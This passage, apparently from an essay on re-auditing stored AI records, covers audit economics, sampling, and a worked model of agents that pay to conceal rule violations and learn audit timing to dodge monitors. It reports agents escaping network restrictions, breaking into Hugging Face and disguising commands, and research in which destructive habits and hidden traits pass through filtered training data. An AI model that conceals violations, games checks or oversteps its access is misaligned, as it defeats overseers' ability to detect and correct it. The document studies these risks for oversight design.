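No real method finds every error. With a sensitivity of 60%, the expected gain from keeping the archive falls from $250,000 to $50,000. False alarms can be just as expensive. A method that finds every error but has a specificity of 99% will flag 9,900 correct records along with the 10,000 wrong ones. Paying a person $20 to check each flag would add $398,000 to the audit and reduce the expected gain to $51,000. With both faults, the company would expect to lose $109,000. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regulators. When there are too few people to review what an AI system flags, its false alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate.

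The assumed audit cost of ten cents a record would also be far too low for long agent logs. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI services to investigate one incident. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR was trying to reconstruct what had happened, which takes much more work than checking short summaries for one kind of error.

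Storing records also creates a privacy risk. Suppose each record is about one person, a leak would do an average of $20 of harm to each, and the chance of a leak in ten years is 1%. The expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × $20, or $200,000, which leaves only $50,000 of the original gain. A 1.25% chance of a leak would eliminate the gain entirely. A leak could also hurt a few people very badly, which the average doesn't show. Most of the harm falls on the people in the records, so a company that counts only its own expenses will tend to keep too much.

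Keeping only part of the archive may be better. Suppose the company can identify the 10% of cases most likely to stay open for years, and these contain half of the errors it could still correct. If storage and audit costs shrink in proportion, keeping only these cases is worth 0.5 × ($500,000 − $10,000) − $20,000, or $225,000, before privacy costs. The expected privacy cost falls to $20,000, so the net gain is $205,000, about four times that of keeping everything. This gain depends on choosing the right cases, and long-running ones may contain more sensitive information than the rest, which would raise the privacy cost.

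### Schedules and triggers

A company that keeps an archive must decide when to audit it again. A fixed schedule is easy to budget for and doesn't require anyone to notice that methods have improved, but many of the audits may only repeat the previous one. If the company in the example ran the best available tools on its whole archive every two years, five audits would cost $500,000. Assuming only the new method could find anything, the company would expect to lose $200,000 overall.

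Alternatively, the company can wait for an event that changes the calculation. The most obvious is a new detector, which turns a 50% chance of a useful method into a certainty. By then the company has already paid for most of the storage, so it only has to compare the audit's cost with the value of the corrections. In the example, the audit would be worth running even if only 5% of the errors were still correctable.

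A newly discovered kind of error raises the estimated error rate, but usually for only some of the records. If researchers find that a model misreads tables with merged cells, the company can start the second audit with the summaries that this model wrote from such tables.

Correcting a record becomes more valuable when the record is reused for a more serious decision. For example, an insurer may later use a summary written to brief a manager as a reason to refuse a claim. Suppose staff reuse 100 summaries in decisions where a mistake costs $50,000. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, while checking all 100 by hand at $50 each costs $5,000. Reuse can justify a second audit even without a new detection method, since a careful person with the source documents may be enough to find the errors.

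Triggers for a second audit work only if someone notices them. Reuse is especially easy to miss, because the person who copies an old summary into a new file may never contact whoever runs the archive. As a sensible compromise, the company can schedule a short review, perhaps twice a year, to list new detection methods, newly reported errors and new uses of the records, and pay for a full audit only if something on the list justifies it. Systems still in use may need closer attention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes assurance levels that range from time-limited audits to continuous verification.

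A schedule has another weakness if the system that writes the records can adapt to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a proposed design for managing AI agents, assigns audits at random because an agent that games its checks can avoid predictable audits. The review date can be public, but the agent should not be able to predict which of its records an auditor will read.

### Why an audit needs two samples

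Suppose an archive has 100,000 logs, and 1,000 of them come from medical decisions. One in ten of the medical logs contains an error, compared with one in 200 of the others. The archive therefore has 100 + 495 = 595 errors, a rate of about 0.6%. The auditor can check up to 1,000 logs with a method that catches every error.

If the auditor checks only the medical logs, they will find all 100 of the most serious errors. But 10% of those logs contain errors, and applying that rate to the whole archive would give an estimate of 10,000 errors, about 17 times the true number. If the auditor instead checks 1,000 logs picked at random from the whole archive, the estimated error rate will probably be close to the true rate, but the sample will contain only about six errors, perhaps one of them medical.

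Splitting the budget lets the auditor estimate the archive's overall error rate and also look for errors where they are most common. In 500 random logs we would expect about three errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 1.7%. The other 500 checks can go to medical logs and should find about 50 errors. The random half is too small for a precise estimate, but it keeps the auditor from judging the whole archive by its worst part. It can also find errors in logs that nobody thought were risky.

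The targeted half can contribute to the estimate too, if the auditor draws it at random within the medical group and records each log's chance of selection. The auditor can then use the weighting that the Urban Institute applied to Virginia's DNA results. Half of the medical logs are in the sample, so each error there counts twice. If the other 500 checks come from the 99,000 remaining logs, each error there counts 198 times. Hand-picked logs can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows their chance of selection.

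### When an agent can hide what it did

The errors discussed so far have been accidents. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score may also try to hide the violation, and more auditing can change how hard it tries. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this problem with a model from the economics of law enforcement.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it chooses the unauthorised action, it also decides how much to conceal, for example by rewriting its command history or taking a step through a part of the system with weaker logging. The provider, the company that trains the agent, commits in advance to a lottery that determines how it will check the agent. It also sets the size of the sanctions and the agent's training objective. The agent understands the lottery and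 picks whatever best serves its training objective.

An invented example shows how the central result works. Suppose a sanction takes 100 points from an agent, and an audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. An agent can give up 3 points to conceal the violation, which lowers the detection rate to 20%. One agent would gain 4 points from the violation and another would gain 10, and both keep the gain even if caught.

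| | 4% of actions audited | 10% of actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 3.2 | 8 |
| Expected cost of a concealed violation | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Agent that would gain 4 | Violates openly | Obeys |
| Agent that would gain 10 | Violates openly | Violates and conceals it |
| Chance of catching each violation | 3.2% | 2% |

More auditing deters one agent and leads the other to hide its violations. The chance of catching each remaining violation falls, even though the company audits two and a half times as often. Someone who saw only the large drop in detections might think the problem was almost gone, when half of the agents were still breaking the rule. Gans and Holden also find that each remaining violation can harm outsiders more, since the concealment itself may do damage.

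To deter the second agent, the company could audit more often or increase the sanction. The concealed violation has a net gain of 10 − 3 = 7 points and a 20% chance of detection in an audit, so the share of actions audited, multiplied by the sanction, must reach 7 / 0.2, or 35 points. The company would need to audit 35% of actions with a sanction of 100 points, but only 1% with a sanction of 3,500. Fines for people are limited by what they can pay, but a provider can choose almost any number of points in an agent's training objective. Rare audits can therefore deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold.

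For audits to deter violations, some evidence must survive the agent's attempts to conceal it. If the agent could give up 3 points to erase all the evidence, a violation would always gain it 7 points, whatever the sanction or audit rate. The agent must also be unable to learn in advance whether an audit is coming. If it could give up 2 points to find out, it would break the rule only when no audit was coming, and the company would have to audit at least 80% of actions to remove the gain, however large the sanction. Finally, the sanction must be able to exceed the reward for the task. If the agent can lose only a reward it couldn't have earned honestly, breaking the rule is never worse for it than stopping, as long as the attempt itself uses no points.

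Gans and Holden use these conditions to explain an incident from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Hochberg (2026) reports in *Fixed or just hidden?* that agents disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined. Gans and Holden conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived these attempts. The conditions on the size of the sanction and the timing of the check failed, because an agent could lose no more than its credit for the task, and because the timing was fixed in advance, which gave agents a reason to learn about it.

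### What the model implies for stored records

The first condition is a strong reason to store logs where the agent has no permission to change or delete them. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, draws this lesson from the paper but notes that the paper's results are theoretical predictions and don't prove that any particular control works.

An archive also helps with the second condition. If the company waits until 2030 to choose which logs from 2026 to check, an agent in 2026 can't learn the choice. The third condition is harder to meet. By 2030 the company will probably have retired the model, and it can't lower the reward that the model received in training. Late re-audits may deter a company's staff, who can still lose their jobs, but there is little reason to expect the same effect on an agent unless the company trained it with similar delayed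 checks.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) casts doubt on some of the model's assumptions. It analyses people or firms that fake their way past an automated decision. In its model, audits determine whether someone uses a particular kind of faking, but not how much they use it. Gans and Holden find an increase in concealment only because their agents can pay to make detection less likely.

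Real agents may not respond to sanctions at all. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in an experiment and kept committing crimes. The median time from a sanction to the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The agent could read the sanctions, but they didn't change its instructions. This is evidence against relying on punishment during a task. It is weaker evidence about sanctions built into training, because those change the model itself.

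Hochberg studies training directly, using a separate mathematical model in which an agent loses its reward when a monitor catches it cheating. The reward is 1, cheating subtracts k from the agent's payoff, and hiding the cheating subtracts a further c. On tasks with no honest solution, the penalty removes cheating only if the monitor catches more than 1 − c − k of the concealed cases. If k and c are both 0.05, the monitor has to catch more than 90%. Otherwise the agent learns to hide its cheating, and the number of flags can fall even though the cheating continues.

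Hochberg proposes checking whether an agent has learned to hide its cheating by using a second monitor that the developer has never used in training. This can be done years later if the logs were stored. If the first monitor's flags dropped after the developer introduced the penalty, but the second monitor finds as much cheating in the later logs as in the earlier ones, the agent probably learned to hide it. The comparison is only fair if the second monitor works equally well on both sets of logs. It may also need many logs, because in Hochberg's model, if concealed cheating becomes ten times rarer, the audit has to be at least ten times larger to find it.

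### What if the harm is already done?

The strongest objection to re-auditing is that it comes too late. Finding an error in 2036 doesn't help a patient who died in 2027 because of a false note, and the money could have paid for a better check before anyone relied on the note.

For decisions that nobody can reverse, the objection is largely right. A random audit can estimate how often agents break a rule, but as Zhu, Zuo and Sun point out in *Blindfold* (2026), checking an email after an agent has sent it can't stop the agent from sending it. In the worked example, the correctable share for such decisions is zero, so the company would lose its $200,000. The money would be better spent checking the record before the agent acts, or restricting what the agent can do without a person's approval. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied how a computational biology laboratory uses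 AI agents, treats setting instructions and limits beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards as separate practices, each necessary and each limited.

Once a better detector exists, a company can usually run it on this week's records to learn whether the system still makes a mistake. So although an old error can teach people how to prevent the next one, this is a weaker reason to keep an archive than it seems. Old records add more when the mistake is too rare to appear in a week's work, or when the company needs to know how long it has been happening and whom it has affected.

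Many decisions, though, have continuing effects that someone can still stop. If an AI scribe wrote "continue" where the doctor said "stop", a correction can't undo the doses the patient has already taken, but it can prevent the next one. The DNA result could not give Marvin Anderson back his 15 years in prison, but it ended a conviction that would otherwise have followed him for life. A refused benefit, a false entry in a credit file and a research result that other people still build on are similar. A second audit is most likely to be worth its cost for records like these, and its value falls with every year that the company delays.

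When an irreversible decision can wait, Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to the decision itself. Suppose an AI analysis recommends demolishing a building worth $10 million, and there is a 5% chance that the analysis is wrong. If a method that would reveal the mistake is six months away, waiting for it is worth up to $500,000, so the owner should wait if the delay costs less than that. A surgeon with a bleeding patient can't wait, so any check of the patient's notes has to use the methods available that day.

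## What should happen when a second audit finds an error?

When a second audit contradicts the first, either may be wrong. The newer method usually uses better tools, but people have had less time to find its faults.

A second opinion can also be wrong. The Mauritshuis, a museum in The Hague, had shown *Saul and David* as a Rembrandt for about 70 years when the art historian Horst Gerson rejected the attribution in 1969, and many scholars agreed with him. In 2015, after eight years of research, the museum concluded that Rembrandt had painted it after all. Someone had cut the painting up and reassembled it in the 19th century, and old overpaint made it hard to judge by eye. The third examination could correct the second because the museum had kept the canvas.

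### Checking the new method first

Before using a new detector on an archive, auditors should test it on records whose accuracy is already known from another method and that its developers did not use to build it. The test set should include both sound and faulty records, all similar to those in the archive. A detector built for transcripts from 2030 might flag one from 2026 just because the format is different.

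Even a good detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are wrong, and the detector catches 90% of errors and clears 98% of sound records. It will flag 90 wrong records and 198 sound ones, so over two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. If a second method with the same rates checks every flag, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first method's, about 81 wrong records and four sound ones remain. A company that contacts people about only these remaining records will be right about 95% of the time. The second check also drops about nine real errors, so the company should keep a list of the discarded flags.

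Reviewers who know what the first check found may lean towards the same answer. In 2006, Dror, Charlton and Péron tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. They gave each one a pair of prints that he or she had judged a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now decided that the prints came from different people, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. Five people are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but because the prints were the same, the story about them probably changed the answers. In a blind review, the organiser mixes flagged records with unflagged ones and doesn't tell the reviewer which are which.

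Whoever checks a reported error should work from the original evidence, as an anti-doping laboratory does when it tests an athlete's second sample. How much confirmation to require before telling anyone depends on how much harm a delay could do and how hard the claim would be to retract. If a detector suggests that a medical note contains the wrong dose, the clinic can ask the doctor to check it today and correct the record later. A public announcement that a scientist's result is false is much harder to take back, so it should require more confirmation.

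### Reopening a case because the science has changed

Courts are reluctant to reopen a conviction just because an expert would now testify differently. Texas made an exception in 2013 with Article 11.073 of its Code of Criminal Procedure. The article applies when relevant scientific evidence was unavailable at trial, or when new evidence contradicts the science the prosecution relied on. The court must also find that the jury would probably not have convicted the person if it had heard the new evidence.

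William Richards was convicted of murdering his wife partly because of a dentist's testimony about a bite mark. The dentist later withdrew the opinion, but in 2012 California's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that this did not make the testimony "false evidence". Because of the case, the legislature widened the definition in 2014 to include opinions that the expert has repudiated or that later research has undermined. The court overturned the conviction in 2016. A later amendment also covers testimony on which a significant dispute has emerged among experts.

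Few applicants succeed in Texas. The Texas Defender Service, a nonprofit law firm, counted 74 applications that the state's highest criminal court decided in the law's first ten years. The court granted 15, about 20%, and none of those 15 came from a person on death row. Most of the successful cases involved DNA, which can directly contradict a verdict. When the new evidence is a change in medical opinion, the state can usually find an expert who still holds the old one. A comparable count for California is hard to find, and its law also covers false evidence unrelated to science.

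Robert Roberson's case is one of the harder ones. A Texas jury convicted him in 2003 of murdering his two-year-old daughter, Nikki, after doctors diagnosed shaken baby syndrome. Many doctors still accept that shaking can kill a child, but they disagree about whether certain internal injuries prove that a child was shaken. In October 2024, the state's highest criminal court overturned Andrew Roark's conviction in another shaken-baby case. A year later, it halted Roberson's execution and sent his case back to the trial court.

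The trial court has moved slowly. In June 2026, Roberson's lawyers submitted arguments for applying the Roark ruling, while the state missed its deadline and asked for more time, according to *New development for death row inmate* by KTBB, an East Texas radio station. On 4 December, the lawyers told the court about Chandler Horak, whose case a Texas prosecutor had dropped in September after talking to a forensic expert and the medical examiner. KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing* reports that they still want the court to schedule a hearing on the evidence. Roberson has now waited more than a year since the stay, under a law written for changes in science.

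### The argument for finality

The legal scholar Paul Bator made the classic argument for finality in 1963. No court can be certain of its verdict, so if the possibility of error were enough to reopen a case, no case would close. A later hearing may also be less accurate than the trial, because witnesses forget or die. Rehearing a case takes judges' time from new cases and makes victims' families go through the evidence again.

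The point about accuracy fails when the evidence has become more informative. A witness to a 1982 crime remembered less by 2001, but the swab in Marvin Anderson's file could by then identify the attacker. The other drawbacks are a reason to require strong new evidence before reopening a case. In 1970, the federal judge Henry Friendly proposed that prisoners should usually have to make a plausible claim of innocence first. Article 11.073 similarly requires that the new science would probably have changed the verdict. Once a prisoner has met that standard, it is hard to see the benefit of keeping the verdict final.

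Sometimes prosecutors themselves no longer want a conviction to be final. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ordered a Texas court to reconsider a murder conviction after the local district attorney wrote that "the State no longer had confidence in the verdict", as Nguyen (2026) reports in *SCOTUS orders Texas court to reconsider man's murder conviction*.

AI records usually need less protection from reopening than court verdicts, because correcting them doesn't put anyone through a second trial. But people may have bought software or published a comparison based on a benchmark score that evaluators later corrected. The corrected page should keep the old score beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, so that these people can explain their decisions.

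### Case by case or all at once

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Boston, admitted to reporting results for samples she had not tested. She had also tampered with some samples to match her results. She had worked on tens of thousands of cases, and often no one could tell which of her results were true.

Massachusetts first tried to deal with the cases one at a time, so defendants had to learn about the problem and ask for help. In January 2017, the state's highest court refused to dismiss all the cases at once but shifted the burden to prosecutors, giving them 90 days to list the cases they wanted to keep and believed they could prove without Dookhan's work. They kept a few hundred, and in April the court dismissed more than 21,000. Reviewing those individually, at 20 hours of a lawyer's time each, would have taken over 230 working years.

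A second chemist, Sonja Farak, had been using drugs from the state's Amherst laboratory, and the courts dismissed thousands more convictions. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which took part in both lawsuits, puts the total for the two scandals at more than 37,000 cases.

Many of those defendants had probably possessed real drugs, so the mass dismissal also overturned correct convictions. This was easier to accept because most of the defendants had already served their short sentences, and the convictions were still affecting their jobs, housing and immigration status. Reviewing files individually, as the FBI did with hair testimony, can distinguish between cases, but people have to wait for their files to be reviewed.

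How to handle faulty AI records depends on what the auditor knows about the fault. If a scoring program used the wrong formula, one correction fixes every score. If an AI scribe invented something in 5% of its notes, deleting every note would destroy far more good information than bad. The clinic could instead immediately mark all the notes as unreliable, then check them individually, starting with those of patients still receiving treatment.

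### Finding everything that relied on the record

Correcting a record doesn't correct the documents and decisions based on it. Since April 2026, the UK Home Office has used an AI tool to summarise each asylum interview transcript for the official who decides the claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries checked, or 22%, failed. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

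A faulty summary doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision, because the error may not have mattered to the claim. To find out whether it did, the Home Office would have to trace each faulty summary to the decision and compare the official's reasons with the transcript. Claimants can't start this process themselves, because although they may correct the interview record, they never see the summary and the Home Office doesn't tell them that AI wrote it.

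A dependency record makes the tracing possible. Each time somebody uses one record to make another, the system stores the identifiers and versions of both, and preferably a note on which part they used and why. Suppose an AI transcript contains an invented sentence. Two summaries are based on the transcript, and three reports are based on the first summary. An auditor can list all five documents in seconds and block their use while someone checks each one. If the invented sentence never reached the second summary, that summary can go back into use.

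If staff record 90% of the links between documents, an auditor who follows them will reach a document four steps away only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Copying and pasting is probably the most common cause of missing links, so it makes sense to have the software record links automatically.

### South Africa's review of policy documents

Without such records, an organisation may have to search by date. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs found apparent AI inventions in the reference list of a white paper on citizenship and immigration that the cabinet had just approved. On 30 April 2026, in *Home Affairs suspends two officials over use of AI "hallucinations"*, the department announced that independent lawyers would review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released to the public.

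The department's own checks had not caught the AI hallucinations in its policy paper. Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026) reports that the news organisation News24 alerted the department. News24 could not trace 102 of the paper's 148 references, according to Briefly News' *Home Affairs Minister suspends 2 senior officials for AI hallucinations* (2026).

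The department withdrew the reference list but kept the white paper. It argued that someone had added the references afterwards, since the text never cites them, and that the paper's policies came from public consultation. If so, no argument in the paper depended on the false sources. But this was the department's own first assessment, and the lack of citations in the text doesn't prove that the authors wrote it without AI. Four days earlier, another minister had withdrawn a draft national policy on AI after News24 found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fictitious, TechCentral reported. That draft was still open for public comment, so withdrawing it was less disruptive than withdrawing an approved policy would have been.

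The starting date is sensible for a first search, but it leaves the reviewers with about three and a half years of documents and little idea of where to begin. If staff had recorded which documents they used AI for, the lawyers could have started with those. The announcement doesn't give a deadline for the review or explain what will happen to decisions based on a faulty policy.

### When the record has become training data

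An error is especially hard to undo once a developer has trained another model on the record containing it. If the error is a wrong unit, the developer can correct the data and retrain. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data, is harder to fix because there may be no faulty record to remove.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through training data that doesn't mention it. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and kept only the answers that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers. After training on 10,000 of these lists, a second copy of the model named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Training on lists from a model that had been trained to behave harmfully also made some copies give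 harmful answers.

The effect was most reliable when both models started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, restates. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J measure how a small change in the weights alters the output for a given input. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student starts from the original weights and trains to match the teacher, its first step d is proportional to the average of JᵀJΔ, so

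Δ · d ∝ average of |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's first step is therefore either towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with the trait. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a small network trained only on random noise and on teacher outputs that did not stand for digits, yet it learned to recognise handwritten digits with accuracy well above chance. The formula covers only a small first step and doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will end up with.

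### Why reading the data is not enough

The trait can be a dangerous habit. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", and trained students on the rest. On new tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model.

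Some of this came from the teacher's terse style, which led students to act without investigating. Students of a teacher that had the same style but favored reversible actions chose destructive ones 6.9% of the time. In a simulation where agents could look around before acting, the biased students destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for that teacher's students. Results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% on the first test. Dang and colleagues also withdrew one of their earlier claims. A trial with 20 tasks had suggested that the habit passed more easily in one direction between larger and smaller models, but the difference disappeared with 100 tasks.

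They then added an AI auditor, which caught all five planted examples of destructive plans and passed three harmless ones. Catching five out of five is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 55%. The auditor removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students were no safer. A better auditor might not have helped, because every remaining plan may have been harmless by itself. The filter had removed every plan for some tasks, so the selection of remaining tasks might have carried information about the teacher.

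People who read the training data can even find the opposite of the trait it passes on. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling their appearance "aesthetically displeasing". Student models trained on faithful paraphrases still picked up the preference for dolphins.

Banning suspicious text helps less than it seems to. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) told a teacher model that it loved snails and asked it for lists of numbers. When they banned digits, the model wrote "Snail". When they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". They also tested subtler traces, such as a digit that the teacher used slightly too often. They found such a trace in 131 combinations of trait, format and model, and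 banning it brought out a new one in 102 of them. Their widest ban reduced the transfer of the trait to a student to a quarter but left the two teachers' outputs 81% as different as before, so the visible difference was a poor guide to what a student would learn.

### How much this matters in practice

Subliminal learning may be rarer in practice than these experiments suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on the settings of LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. However, Kim and Choi trained all of their students' weights and still measured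 transfer.

A dataset may be unsafe even if a student model trained on it shows no sign of the teacher's trait. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE, their method for recovering a teacher's prompt from its data, on datasets that had not affected the student, and it still found the trait. When they changed how they trained the student, for instance by adjusting only the part that represents words, the trait appeared there too. A developer who clears a dataset after testing one student may therefore find the trait in another student trained with different settings.

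A bias can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. In phantom transfer, it passes between different companies' models through ordinary text, even after a filter has removed every mention of it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for such biases in whole datasets. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences. They then searched a large vocabulary for the 20 terms closest to the average.

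With a clean version of the model that wrote the data, the closest terms pointed to the true bias in 97% of cases and to any given wrong one in 7%. With other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. Knowing which model wrote the data made the check much better because the subtraction then removed that model's ordinary style. The task was easier than it would be in practice, since every dataset had a single bias throughout.

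Other checks look at the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits from the changes LoRA makes to a model, without the training data. Such checks can also miss traits. Madl passed on a tendency to agree with false statements even after excluding words of agreement and correction from the training, and four audits failed to detect it. Egan and colleagues point out that methods for preventing transfer, such as adding the teacher's prompt to the training examples, require the developer to know the trait already.

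Inspection can rule out errors that are visible in individual records, such as wrong units or invented citations, but it can't show that data is safe if the teacher model that produced it later turns out to have had a dangerous trait. The developer should treat every dataset from that teacher, and every model trained on one, as suspect until behavioural tests and checks of the whole dataset give some reason for confidence. Models that the teacher only graded should also be treated as suspect, because *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait can pass through the scores an AI judge gives during training, although not in every setting.

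The developer can make such a list only if it recorded which model and prompt produced each dataset, how it filtered the data, which judges it used, and which models it trained on the data. Without these records, it would have to test every model it had trained since it started using the teacher, much as the lawyers in South Africa have to read every policy since November 2022.
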